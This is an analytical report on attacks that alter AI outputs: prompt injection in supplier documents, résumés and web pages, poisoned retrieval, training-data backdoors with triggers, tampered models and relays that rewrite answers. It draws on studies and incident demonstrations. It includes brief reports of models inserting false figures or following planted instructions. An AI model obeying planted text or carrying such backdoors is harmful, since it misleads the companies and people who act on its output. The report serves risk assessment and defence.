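Some attackers want to change the output itself. Watson and colleagues tested six jobs in which a model turns industrial paperwork into a structured document: product data records, hazard summaries, maintenance orders, supplier quotations, quality inspections and customs forms. Other software may act on these documents without anyone rereading the originals. The planted text was meant to make the model ignore its instructions, leave something out, insert false information, break the required format or reveal something confidential.

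In tests by Watson and colleagues, 65.1% of 3,000 attacks succeeded, an average that mostly reflects which models they chose. Attacks succeeded 84% to 90% of the time against three small open models, 55.8% against GPT-4o, and 10.7% against a Claude Sonnet model, which the paper calls version 4.6 in one place and version 5 in others. Half the attacks were inserted directly into the prompt, which an intermediary could edit but a supplier normally cannot. Attacks hidden in source documents succeeded 57.0% of the time.

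False information was the most successful payload in every job. It worked every time on GPT-4o and 45% of the time on the Claude model, which never obeyed an order to ignore its instructions. Watson and colleagues suggest that a request to correct a figure looks like normal use. This fits the pattern Zhang and colleagues found, except that here the attacker could deliver the falsehood as an instruction to change something.

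The exact numbers are doubtful because Watson and colleagues searched each output for telltale text from the attack and did not check whether the clean outputs were correct. In one procurement job, the Claude model kept the true price of $11,040 and warned that the document contained an instruction to change it to one cent. A buyer would want this response, but a search for the planted price could count it as a successful attack. The opposite problem arose in another job, where the model warned about a suspicious confidential section but repeated the section's secret reference number in the warning.

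In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong (2026) measured how much this choice of scoring can matter. They gave a small Llama model 100 questions, along with passages from a document collection in which they had planted one false passage per question. The attacker's false answer appeared in 60 of the 100 replies. A second model judged that 35 replies endorsed that answer, with another 9 uncertain. Adding a defence called TrustRAG cut the number of endorsements by about two thirds, to 11. The false answer still appeared in 60 replies, but many now mentioned it in order to question it.

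### Poisoned retrieval

Dahal and Xiong's planted passages are an example of poisoned retrieval, the attack on a document store introduced earlier. As Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Confundo*, the software cuts each document into chunks and indexes them. It then compares each incoming question with every chunk and passes the few best matches to the model. The attacker therefore has to write text that ranks near the top for the expected question and leads the model to give the false answer. Unlike poisoned training data, a planted document leaves the model unchanged, so deleting it from the store removes the source of the problem.

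*PoisonedRAG* (2024) made this threat widely known. Its attack planted five texts for each target question in a store of millions and produced the attacker's chosen answer 90% of the time. Five can be enough because the model receives only the few texts that the software fetches. If the attacker wrote all of them, the model has nothing to compare them with. According to *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), *PoisonedRAG* works only when the planted texts outnumber the correct ones among those fetched. The size of the store may still make some difference. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) cites a reproduction in which success fell as the store grew from tens of documents to more than a thousand.

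More recent experiments suggest that the early success rates overstate how often attacks work in many real systems. One reason is the reranker, a second model that compares each candidate chunk with the question and keeps only the best. Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, tested a version of the *PoisonedRAG* attack on 500 questions. It succeeded 72.6% of the time without a reranker and 32% to 35% with one, even though the reranker had not been trained on any attacks. They also added the question to every candidate, so that planted texts already containing it no longer had an advantage.

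The reranker weakened some attacks more than others. The success rate of planted instructions fell from 67.2% to below 5%, but that of simple false passages fell only from 37.0% to about 29%. After reranking, these passages were nearly as effective as *PoisonedRAG*. With no attack and no reranker, the system answered only 33.4% of questions correctly by the paper's measure, so attack success rates might be quite different in a company with a more accurate system.

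Hu and colleagues found that earlier attacks lost much of their effect when the software split the planted text in two during ordinary document processing, and that slightly rewording the question could halve their success. Many earlier tests had used very short documents and the exact question the attacker had prepared for.

Attackers can adjust to these obstacles. Hu and colleagues trained a model to write planted texts that survive cutting and rewording, without access to the target system. Under realistic conditions, its texts were up to 1.68 times as effective as earlier attacks at producing false answers. Yang and colleagues report that their new attack remains strong against rerankers, even with a single planted document in which about 1% of the text is changed. The full version requires access to the reranker's internal parameters, which an attacker could plausibly have if the company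 uses a public reranker.

In *Divide and Doubt*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) designed an attack to evade defences that look for suspiciously similar passages. They wrote the planted passages in different styles and used one of them to cast doubt on the evidence for the correct answer. None of the passages contained instructions for the model. They counted an attack as successful only if the reply contained the false answer and left out the true one. Their method matched or beat earlier attacks in most of the set-ups tested. Combining keyword search with search by meaning makes poisoning harder, but *Semantic Chameleon* (2026) found that attacks written for both still succeeded 20% to 44% of the time. Its results varied between document collections, and some of its comparisons used as few as nine trials.

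Most of these experiments use general knowledge questions and large public document collections, often taken from Wikipedia. The packaging company's document store differs in ways that could help an attacker. The attacker can easily guess that the assistant will look up a supplier's bank account, which it will do every month. There may also be only one genuine contract that gives the account number, so few genuine documents would contradict a planted one. On the other hand, an outsider can edit a public web page more easily than a company's contract folder, and the payment software does not have to take the account number from a document.

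### From success rates to losses

All these rates describe what happens once an attack reaches the model. Zhang and colleagues paired each attack with a task that would lead the agent to the targeted decision, and the competition put the planted text directly into the conversation. A real supplier might plant text in a document that nobody asks the assistant to read, or that the assistant reads only to find a delivery date.

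The simulated tools also carry out requests more readily than many real ones. In the marketplace cases, an attack counts as successful as soon as the agent issues the wrong refund. A company's payment system might reject an account that is missing from the supplier file, or hold any payment above a certain amount. It might also let the assistant do more than anyone realised, and an experiment can only test the permissions its designers chose.

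None of the experiments included an approver. In the competition, a language model judged whether the agent's reply hid the attack, which is weak evidence about whether an accounts clerk would notice, especially one who knows that the supplier never changes banks. But a clerk who has approved 200 correct payments in a row may not check the next one carefully. The experiments also leave out much of the risk to an attacker. Participants could fail thousands of times without consequences, while a supplier caught doctoring an invoice could lose a customer or face prosecution.

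The biggest gap in these experiments is that they don't measure how often real attacks occur, because the experimenters choose the number of attacks. Suppose a company processes 50,000 supplier documents a year, 17% of attacks on the model succeed, and later checks miss one corrupted payment in ten. If one document in 10,000 contains an attack, the company will make a wrong payment about once every 12 years. If one in 100 does, it will make eight or nine a year. Halving the attacks' success rate would halve the number of wrong payments in either case, but moving from the lower attack frequency to the higher one multiplies it by 100.

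## Experiments with poisoned models and answers altered in transit

Planted text has to mislead the model each time the model reads it. An attacker can avoid this by corrupting the model during training or by changing its answers before they reach the company.

### How training ties a trigger to a behaviour

During training, a language model repeatedly predicts the next token of a document, and the training program adjusts the weights to make the correct token more likely. Suppose a few hundred documents contain an odd phrase, and the same kind of text always follows it. Learning this link reduces the model's errors on those documents, so training creates a backdoor with the phrase as its trigger. Since the phrase appears almost nowhere else, learning the link hardly affects the model's other predictions, and no clean document contradicts it.

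Researchers used to express the amount of poisoned data as a percentage of the training data. At 0.1%, a figure from earlier experiments, an attacker would have to plant 260 million tokens to poison a model trained on 260 billion. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the percentage hardly matters. The team, mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They increased the training text in proportion to model size, so the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest.

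Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger (the word "SUDO" in angle brackets) and several hundred random tokens. The attack was meant to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger, so the team compared how unpredictable the model's output was with and without it. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250. Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest model's training data.

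The pattern also held in fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model to a task. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to obey harmful requests only when they contained a trigger. The attack's success depended heavily on the number of poisoned examples but little on the number of clean ones, which ranged from 1,000 to 100,000.

### From gibberish to a wrong account number

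The packaging company's approver would notice gibberish at once. To redirect the €18,400, a poisoned model would have to detect that it was drafting a payment, put one particular account number in the right field, and get everything else right. The gibberish backdoor needs none of this, because the model is meant to output gibberish after the trigger whatever the task.

In its account of the study, Anthropic says the team chose gibberish partly because they could measure it without further training. It also says it is unclear whether the result holds for larger models or for more complex behaviour, such as writing vulnerable code, which earlier work had found harder to plant. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) similarly argues, in relation to data theft, that the result makes poisoning more plausible but does not prove that 250 documents could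 install a complex policy in a frontier model.

The models in the main experiment also had not been trained to act as assistants. In a separate test, Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. The backdoor slowly weakened as the model trained further on clean text.

### Poison that survives later training

Developers usually fine-tune a raw model on examples of good answers, then train it on pairs of better and worse answers, and often finish with tasks that a program can mark. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government programme that studied backdoors, summarises an earlier test of whether poison survives the first two stages. Poisoning 0.1% of the raw model's training data had a measurable effect after those stages for three of the attacker's four goals, including manipulating the model's beliefs.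 Poison meant to make the model produce gibberish survived when it made up only 0.001% of the data.

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from the one behind *Confundo*, extended such a test to a working agent. Hu's team trained three small models from scratch on 100 billion tokens each, with 0.1% of that text poisoned, and then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that type commands on a computer. The backdoor was supposed to make the agent download and run a script from the attacker's web address.

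The most effective poisoned documents stated the rule as a fact in ordinary prose, for example in a note about a software fix. The most effective trigger was a file path containing a company's name, which the user's request would supply. When these documents and this trigger were combined, 92.7% of test requests led the 4-billion-parameter agent to issue the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts. The rate was 51.9% for the 1.7-billion-parameter agent and 13.1% for the smallest. On a standard set of clean requests, the poisoned agents never issued the command. A single attempt would probably succeed less often, so the 92.7% overstates the risk to an invoice that the assistant handles once.

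The dose was also large, since 0.1% came to roughly half a million documents. With 2,500 documents, the fewest Hu and colleagues tried, the agent issued the command on 1.4% of requests, again with 32 attempts at each. That figure comes from a single training run in which the trigger was a rare string of symbols. Even at the full dose, that kind of trigger worked far less often than the file path, so 1.4% may understate the effect 2,500 documents could have.

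This seems closer to payment fraud than the gibberish test is. A supplier's name is ordinary text that will appear on the invoice without the attacker's help, and a thief's account number is a fixed string, like the web address. Hu and colleagues did not test whether poison can teach a model to adapt its errors to each case, for example by inserting a subtle flaw into whatever code it is editing. A misleading contract summary would need something like that.

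Poison added during fine-tuning can be less durable. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) taught models to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger phrase. Poisoning 90 of the 4,500 examples in which the model should refuse (2%) made the attack succeed more than 90% of the time. Clean training on pairs of better and worse answers then brought the success rate close to zero.

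However, the backdoor came back when the attacker also poisoned a small share of the answer pairs. In one version of this later training, poisoning only the earlier examples or only 5% of the pairs had little effect, but doing both worked. A company that tested each dataset separately could therefore conclude that neither posed a threat.

Clean training removed this backdoor but not the one in the command-typing agent, even though both teams took safety examples from the same public collection. One likely reason is that those examples teach a model to refuse harmful requests, and Sanderson and colleagues' backdoor was meant to prevent such refusals. The examples do not train it to unlearn a link between a file path and a download command, or between a supplier's name and an account number. The teams also planted the poison at different stages, so this comparison is only suggestive.

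Adding clean data can make a backdoor stronger. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A second copy of the model, fine-tuned on these lists alone, never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users to the training data, the fine-tuned copy answered in German 72% of the time when a request mentioned Michael, and never on the comparison requests.

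They propose that because the 5,000 lists all contain both the name and the number task, the model cannot learn from them which one goes with German. The clean lists contain the task without the name or German, so the model can learn that German goes with the name. In Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning tests, the data always included harmful requests without the trigger, so the model had this contrast from the start.

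The number lists work only if the model that writes them and the model that learns from them start out the same, which an outside attacker may be unable to arrange. But Clarke and colleagues found the same effect without matching models, using bird names copied from a nineteenth-century book. So if a company sets aside a suspicious batch of training data, trains a test model on it and sees nothing wrong, it has not shown that the batch is safe.

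### Edited models under a familiar name

An attacker can also take a finished model, change it and offer it for download. In *PoisonGPT* (2023), Huynh and Hardouin altered GPT-J-6B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, so that it gave a false answer on one subject and performed as before on others. They uploaded it to Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models. According to the AI Incident Database, the altered model credited a Soviet cosmonaut with the first moon landing, and the account offering it was called "EleuterAI", without the "h". Its page warned that this was not the real EleutherAI and that the model was for research, but did not mention the false answer.

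Standard benchmarks did not reveal the change. One wrong fact barely affects the score on a test with thousands of questions. The undetectable-backdoor theorem described earlier concerns a much stronger form of concealment, which an attacker does not need if nobody tests the model on the altered fact.

This edit would do little harm to the packaging company, because its assistant reads account numbers from documents rather than recalling them from training. A false fact in the weights is more dangerous when staff rely on a model to answer from what it learned in training, such as when they ask whether a chemical needs an export licence.

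PoisonGPT shows that someone could pass off an edited model, but it doesn't measure how many companies have downloaded one. More recent work looks at tampering with a model's actions rather than its facts. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) describes three ways to compromise an agent: a base model that already contains a backdoor, poisoned fine-tuning data, and a poisoned environment. In the third, the attacker plants content where an agent is working while its owner records the agent's actions as future training data. If a doctored invoice fools the agent during recording, a later agent trained on that data could make the same mistake.

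### Why encryption does not protect an answer from a relay

Web connections use an encryption protocol called TLS, which stops outsiders from reading or changing traffic between two machines. If the company's software connects directly to the model provider, those are the only two machines involved. If it uses an intermediary, called a relay, there are two separate connections. The relay decrypts the company's request, checks which model the company wants, and encrypts the request again for the provider. The answer returns the same way, so the relay holds it unencrypted and can replace an account number in it before passing it on. TLS doesn't reveal this change to the company because it only detects changes made after the answer leaves the relay.

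Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting the Response Path*, point out that the relay breaks no encryption, because the customer has authorised it to read the traffic. The customer has not authorised it to change anything, but the usual set-up does not separate permission to read from permission to change. Unless the provider signs its answers, the customer has no original to compare with what it receives.

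Luo and colleagues looked at 25 popular agents and chat programs for which a custom connection would make sense, and found that 23 let users supply their own credentials or address. People use relays to reach several models through one account, to pay less, or to get around regional restrictions.

A relay may also buy its access from another relay. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (Crosley, 2026) describes a chain in which a marketplace reseller buys from an aggregator, the aggregator uses a large routing service, and the routing service contacts the company hosting the model. Each of them can read and change the answer, but the customer sees only the reseller.

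### A test of 428 relays

In *Your Agent Is Mine*, Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) tested 28 paid relays bought through Taobao, Xianyu and Shopify-hosted shops, and 400 free ones from public communities. As Crosley explains, they ran a coding agent through each relay in an isolated environment, gave it realistic programming tasks, and executed every returned command while watching for suspicious activity.

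Nine relays, one paid and eight free, inserted malicious code. They replaced a command, or the name of a software package to install, with one that the attacker controlled, and kept the format that the agent expected. Two did this only under certain conditions. One started only after it had handled 50 requests. The other acted only when the agent was running commands without asking for approval and the project used the programming languages Rust or Go. Either could pass a short trial, and other relays in the sample may have had triggers that the researchers never set off.

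Liu and colleagues also sent planted credentials through the relays. With 17 relays, someone then used the researchers' cloud credentials, and with one, someone stole cryptocurrency, which Crosley valued at less than $50. Such thefts don't alter the answer, but they show that some operators, or people with access to their traffic, exploit what they can read.

The share of relays that altered answers, about 2%, is a poor estimate of the risk to a typical company. Crosley notes that most of the sample came from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities, and that it left out enterprise services. Only one of the 28 paid relays was bad, and even if the researchers had picked the 28 at random, that result would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 0.1% to 18%. The definition was narrow, though, so a relay that changed a figure in a summary or an account number in a payment would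 not have counted.

An honest relay can still send its customers' traffic through a dishonest one. Liu and colleagues set up poorly secured relays as decoys and waited for others to find them. The decoys handled about 2 billion tokens of other people's traffic, including 440 sessions of the coding agent Codex. In 401 of those sessions, the agent was already running commands without approval. The researchers could have changed those commands, and the users probably didn't know the decoys were there.

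### What an altered answer does when it arrives

*Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four coding agents act on what a bad relay sends, using 400 malicious changes. The simplest kind of change replaced the whole answer with a malicious command. Others added a command to the real answer, rewrote the model's explanation to match the command, or generated a new answer that blended real and malicious content. Without added safeguards, none of the agents stopped any of these kinds of change. An agent is built to carry out the model's commands, and these agents had no way to tell that the commands came from someone else.

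Luo and colleagues tested subtler errors by having agents fix real bugs in Django, a widely used web framework. Their relay rewrote one part of the model's answer to introduce a security flaw, then used the customer's account to have the same model reword the surrounding text. In 69% of cases, the repair passed the public tests but failed a hidden security test. This is much closer than gibberish to the example of the invoice with a wrong account number and a reassuring note. On a separate benchmark of general agent tasks, tampering by a relay misdirected the agent while still completing the user's task 89.1% of the time, compared with 42.6% for prompt injection.

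### How the routes compare

The table sets these routes beside the planted documents of the previous section.

| Route | Access the attacker needs | Main cost | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted document | A way to send the company something its assistant will read | Finding text that misleads the model | Usually one company at a time, but the text is easy to reuse |
| Poisoned data for the raw model | Web pages that a developer collects and keeps | 250 documents for gibberish, perhaps far more for a lasting action, and a long wait | Every user of the model who meets the trigger |
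| Poisoned fine-tuning data | Influence over a company's own training examples | As few as 90 examples in one test | Users of that company's model |
| Edited model | An account on a public site | Editing the model and getting people to trust it | Everyone who downloads it |
| Relay | Control of a service that carries the company's traffic | Attracting customers or breaking into an existing service | Every request and answer that passes through |

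For a thief who wants one payment from the packaging company, a doctored invoice is by far the cheapest attack. But it works only if it fools the model, and newer models may be harder to fool. *Proof-Gated Signing* (2026) includes a small test in which two Claude models operated a cryptocurrency wallet. Both ignored a fake invoice with the attacker's address but accepted a fraudulent deposit address planted in documentation. The models knew they were in a test environment, which may have made them more careful.

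Poisoning a raw model reaches the most companies but gives the attacker the least control. Anthropic argues that attackers have always had more trouble getting their material into the training data than producing enough of it, since someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make that page longer. Getting material in may not be very hard, however. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, which would make up about 0.27% of one common training dataset. The attacker would then have to wait for a developer to train and release a model, and hope that the backdoor survived and that the packaging company chose that model.

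A supplier trying to poison the company's fine-tuning data writes the invoices, but the model normally learns its answers from the company's own payment records. To teach it a wrong account number, the supplier would first have to get wrong payments into those records, and would by then already have the money.

A relay gives the attacker much more precision. Its operator sees each request, so they can ignore thousands of small payments, alter one large one, and stop if the customer seems suspicious. Customers may also cover the relay's running costs. But a company can avoid this risk by connecting directly to the provider, whereas its invoice assistant has to open suppliers' invoices.

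## What has been observed in deployed systems

The packaging company's assistant has to open whatever its suppliers send, so its risk depends heavily on how often real documents contain planted text. The earlier calculation of wrong payments used rates from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100. Researchers have found planted text in about 1 in 124,000 public web pages, far below that range, and in about 1 in 100 job applications, at the top of it.

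Both figures count attempts, meaning documents that contain planted text. An attempt succeeds if a model reads the text and changes its output as a result. It causes a loss if somebody then acts on the altered output and is worse off. For example, if the model ignores text planted in an invoice, the attack remains an attempt. If the model drafts the wrong payment but the approver notices, the attack has succeeded without causing a loss. There is plenty of evidence about attempts on deployed systems, but much less about successes and losses.

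### Planted instructions on web pages

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses for text that tries to command a language model. These were about half of the addresses in the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The search used 3,963 phrases, such as orders to ignore earlier instructions. The same phrases also appear in tutorials and news stories about prompt injection, so the researchers checked the 27,860 matches and confirmed 12,075. The confirmed matches were on 9,676 pages at 285 hosts (roughly, websites).

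That works out at one page in 124,000. Khodayari and colleagues found another 3,312 injections through Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected servers, bringing the total to 15,387. These additional injections help show what people plant but not how common injections are, because the researchers found them by searching for the phrases directly.

Most of these texts are near copies of one another. The researchers sorted them into 363 templates, and 54 of those account for 95% of the total. The most common template, with 3,504 copies, is a command for the model to forget its instructions and return random numbers. Five of the ten templates found on the most pages appear on only one or two hosts each, and on at most six hosts altogether, yet they make up 28% of all the injections. The number of injections is therefore a poor guide to the number of attackers.

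In the Common Crawl sample, site operators had put 81% of the injections on their own sites. Another 18% were in material that other people supply to a platform, such as job adverts, and only 2% were in comments and similar posts. Few of the injections therefore fit the usual picture of an outsider sneaking text onto somebody else's page.

The table shows the apparent aims of the injections. Some have more than one aim, so the counts add up to more than 15,387.

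| Apparent aim | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt or corrupt automated processing | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Restrict the reuse of personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Reveal that a visitor is an AI program | 3,096 | 245 |
| Override the model's instructions for no clear purpose | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, a source or a person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Extract confidential data | 13 | 10 |

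Most of the disruptive texts are instructions to produce rubbish, such as random numbers or endless repetition, and they seem to be aimed mainly at programs that collect web pages in bulk. If the packaging company's assistant summarised a supplier's page and returned random numbers, the site would have altered the output, but nobody would act on it. The second row hardly describes an attack, since site owners presumably have some say over how others reuse their content. The third row includes forums and application forms that try to catch automated sign-ups by asking any AI visitor to put a certain word in its reply.

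Most of the tampering that would worry a company is in the fifth row. These texts are instructions to the model to praise a product, treat a page as the authority on its subject, give only positive reviews or recommend a job candidate. They make up about a tenth of the total. Here too, a few sites have a large effect on the count, as two hosts account for all 542 demands to cite a particular source.

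Khodayari and colleagues classed 87% of the injections as invisible to people reading the pages. About half were in HTTP headers, the technical information that a server sends with a page and that browsers do not display. Among the pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, 66% already contained an injection then.

To test whether the injections work, the researchers picked 100 different ones at random and asked 13 models to summarise the pages containing them, giving each model every page in four formats. The models followed the planted text in 81 of 5,200 trials, or 1.6%. When the researchers reduced the pages to plain text, the rate was 3.9% on average and 8.0% for small models. With the HTML left in, it was 1.1%, perhaps because the code shows the model that somebody has hidden the text. But in 20% of the HTML trials the model gave no usable answer, largely because the page was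 too long, and this accounts for some of the lower rate. Models whose weights are not public, such as OpenAI's GPT models, followed the text in 5 of 800 trials. In six trials across all the models, the model pointed out the injection but still followed it.

Combining the two measurements gives a roughly one in eight million chance that an assistant summarising a random web page would follow a planted instruction. This estimate is crude, and assistants do not read pages at random. For example, someone who asks an assistant to compare suppliers sends it to the pages whose owners most want to influence the comparison.

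The search was also limited to phrases that give orders, which helps explain why 99% of what it found tries to override the model's task. It would miss a page that falsely claimed a supplier had a safety certificate or had moved banks, and the experiments described earlier suggest that false claims can be harder to filter out than orders. The count, which the researchers call a lower bound, leaves out pages behind a login, text that a site shows only to AI visitors, and most injections in languages other than English. It may also be out of date already. Khodayari and colleagues cite a Google analysis in which malicious injections in Common Crawl rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

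### Hidden text in job applications

Job applicants have a stronger motive than most website owners to manipulate an AI system, and they send their documents straight to the system they want to influence. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined 196,682 résumés from the recruitment software company hireEZ. The team's software looked for text that a person would not see because it was tiny, matched the background or left almost no mark on the page. Such text can be accidental, for example when a conversion program leaves part of a watermark behind, so a language model then judged whether each passage was a deliberate attempt to influence the screening. The software flagged 2,030 résumés, or about 1%.

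After checking samples by hand, the researchers estimated that 86% of the flags were correct, which would lower the rate to about 0.9%. They still describe 1% as a conservative lower bound because the software may have missed some cases. They also reviewed 100 résumés that two different detectors had passed and found no hidden text, but that sample is small. If 3% of the passed résumés had hidden text, a sample of 100 would still contain none about one time in 20. The true rate is probably near 1%, but this check does not rule out a rate several times higher.

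Over 90% of the flagged résumés hid lists of skills, extra experience, or job requirements copied word for word from the advert, rather than instructions to the model. Only about 140 résumés, or 1 in 1,400, contained an instruction. This is almost the reverse of the web measurement, probably largely because Khodayari and colleagues searched for instructions, while Zhang and colleagues searched for anything hidden.

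The hidden claims may not be attacks on AI. Applicants were already hiding keywords in 2019, before companies commonly used language models for screening, and an ordinary keyword search is just as easy to fool. By the test of authority described at the start, applicants are the right source for a list of their own skills, so a false claim in plain view would be a lie rather than tampering. Hiding the claim makes it worse, because the recruiter cannot question something that only the software can read. That seems enough to call it tampering, although a fairly mild form if the skills are real.

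The share of résumés flagged has fallen since 2024, although some coverage implies otherwise. In the study's longer dataset, the share stayed between 0.6% and 0.8% from 2019 to 2023, rose to about 1.2% in 2024 and fell to 0.67% in the second half of 2025. A second dataset, which starts in July 2024, shows a fall from about 1.5% to about 1.0%. The estimated number of flagged résumés in that dataset kept rising, but only because more people were applying. Duke University's *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools* nevertheless describes a trend that is accelerating quickly.

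The Independent reports a much higher figure from ManpowerGroup, a large US staffing company, which detected hidden text in roughly 10% of the résumés it scanned with a new AI system. Its head of AI solutions, however, put the share of all résumés at "probably" a single-digit percentage. ManpowerGroup may also be counting text hidden by accident, but that can hardly explain the whole gap. In the hireEZ data, only about 2% of résumés had any suspicious hidden text even before the language model filtered out accidental cases.

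Companies that rely on general-purpose detectors will miss most of this hidden text. Zhang and colleagues tested three such detectors on 10,000 résumés, 100 of which contained confirmed hidden text. Two detectors caught 7 and 5 of the 100. The third caught 87 but also flagged nearly every other résumé, so more than 99% of its alarms were false. This is the same false-alarm problem with rare attacks that the earlier hypothetical calculation showed, now observed in real documents.

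Sometimes a person notices the hidden text. People Matters' *Job seekers are hiding AI prompts in resumes to influence hiring decisions* reports that Paul Lee, who runs the captioning company InnoCaption, found about 1,500 characters of white text on a white background in an application for a legal and compliance job. The text contained instructions for AI systems to disregard their earlier commands and rate the applicant highly.

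It is unknown how many applicants got an interview because of hidden text. The hireEZ data include no hiring decisions, and the researchers chose not to try the attacks on live screening systems. *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models* (Baxi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports controlled experiments on self-promotional text that adds no qualifications, but these cannot show what happened to the applicants who used hidden text.

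### Companies that plant recommendations

Some websites display a "Summarize with AI" button beside their articles, a link that opens the visitor's own AI assistant with a request already filled in. Microsoft (2026) found that some companies use this request to also ask the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it in future. If the assistant saves this instruction in memory that carries over between conversations, it may still favour the company weeks later.

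The user chose to click only to get a summary, but the assistant receives the whole request as if the user had typed it. Training a model to distrust documents and web pages might therefore not help, because this instruction arrives in the user's message, the input the model has most reason to follow.

Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers reviewed links to AI assistants in email traffic and found 50 distinct prompts of this kind from 31 companies. The companies were in more than a dozen industries, including finance, health and legal services. All were legitimate businesses, and one sold security products. Microsoft traced the practice to free tools that website owners can easily install. Promoters of these tools present the practice as a way to get cited more often in AI answers.

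These numbers cover what companies wrote and sent out. Microsoft does not report how many people clicked, how many assistants saved the instruction or whether any later recommendation changed. It says the effect varied between assistants and over time. It has added protections to its own assistant, Copilot, and in several cases could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier.

Microsoft's account opens with a story, which it labels hypothetical, about a finance chief who asks an AI assistant to research cloud suppliers. The assistant strongly recommends a fictitious supplier whose button the executive clicked weeks before, and the company commits millions to a contract. Microsoft then says this "isn't a thought experiment". It did observe attempts at this kind of manipulation, but the lost millions are hypothetical.

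Suppose somebody in the packaging company's purchasing team clicks such a button on a cardboard maker's blog, and a month later asks the assistant which firms to invite to bid. The cardboard maker is at the top of the list. It may deserve that place, but the company has no record of what an unbiased recommendation would have been, so a slightly worse contract could run for years before anybody questioned it.

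### What incident databases record

Entries in public databases of AI incidents can be unreliable even on simple facts, which limits their use as evidence of successful attacks and losses. OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026) is an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, with a summary written by an AI system. It gives the number of companies involved as over 50, but Microsoft counted 31 companies and 50 prompts. The entry also treats a set of observed attempts as an incident, so adding up entries without reading them would mix attempts with harm.

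Practitioners' votes decided the ranking in earlier editions of OWASP's list of risks, but the 2026 edition uses incident data more systematically. According to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a summary by the security vendor Invicti, OWASP now checks the vote against 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, 6,639 of which had enough detail to classify. The vote still makes up three quarters of the score.

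Prompt injection came first in the vote, but it would not have made the top ten on incident data alone. Invicti does not report what share of the incidents involved prompt injection, but the ranking implies an upper limit. If each incident belongs to one category, and at least ten categories had more incidents than prompt injection, then prompt injection accounts for less than one eleventh of the 6,639 incidents. That is about 600 at most, and it could be far fewer.

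OWASP's explanation, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine, is that "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". This may well be part of the answer, but a shortage of attackers or a large number of unnoticed attacks would also produce a low incident count. Invicti is therefore wrong to conclude from low counts that the defences are working.

A vulnerability database mostly records flaws found in products, whether or not a criminal ever used them. An entry therefore does not show that a company was attacked, let alone that it suffered a loss. It is also easier to file an entry for a software bug with a version number and a fix than for an assistant that treated a false statement in one supplier's invoice as true.

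Classification adds more uncertainty. If planted text makes an agent email a customer list to a stranger, a reviewer could reasonably classify the incident as prompt injection, as excessive agency (because the agent had more access than it needed), or as disclosure of sensitive information. The last two rank second and third on OWASP's list. Some incidents in those two categories may have begun with planted text, but the totals do not show how many.

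Misinformation ranked near the bottom of the practitioners' vote but near the top of the incident record, the opposite of prompt injection. The category covers wrong answers that seem credible enough to influence a decision, and most of them presumably come from models' own mistakes. But an account number that an attacker has altered looks like any other wrong number until somebody investigates, so the category could include a few unrecognised cases of tampering.

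### Cases in which the wrong answer was the harm

In the case closest to the invoice example, Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity demonstrated in August 2024 that an outsider could change what Microsoft 365 Copilot told an employee about a supplier's bank account. Copilot answers questions by searching a company's emails and files. Bargury sent an email containing planted text, and when the employee asked for the supplier's bank details, Copilot used the email and gave the attacker's account instead. Microsoft said it was working with him to assess his findings. The demonstration is more than two years old, so it is weak evidence of how Copilot would respond today. It does show that the attack was possible in a product companies were already using, and that the attacker only needed to be able to send an email.

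In July 2025, Marco Figueroa of 0DIN, a Mozilla programme that pays people for reporting flaws in AI systems, demonstrated a similar attack on Google's Gemini. He put invisible text in an email. When the recipient asked Gemini to summarise the email, the summary included a false warning that the recipient's password was no longer safe, with a phone number to call. People who would distrust such a warning in a stranger's email may trust it in Google's own summary. Google said it had seen no sign of anyone using the technique against real users and was adding defences.

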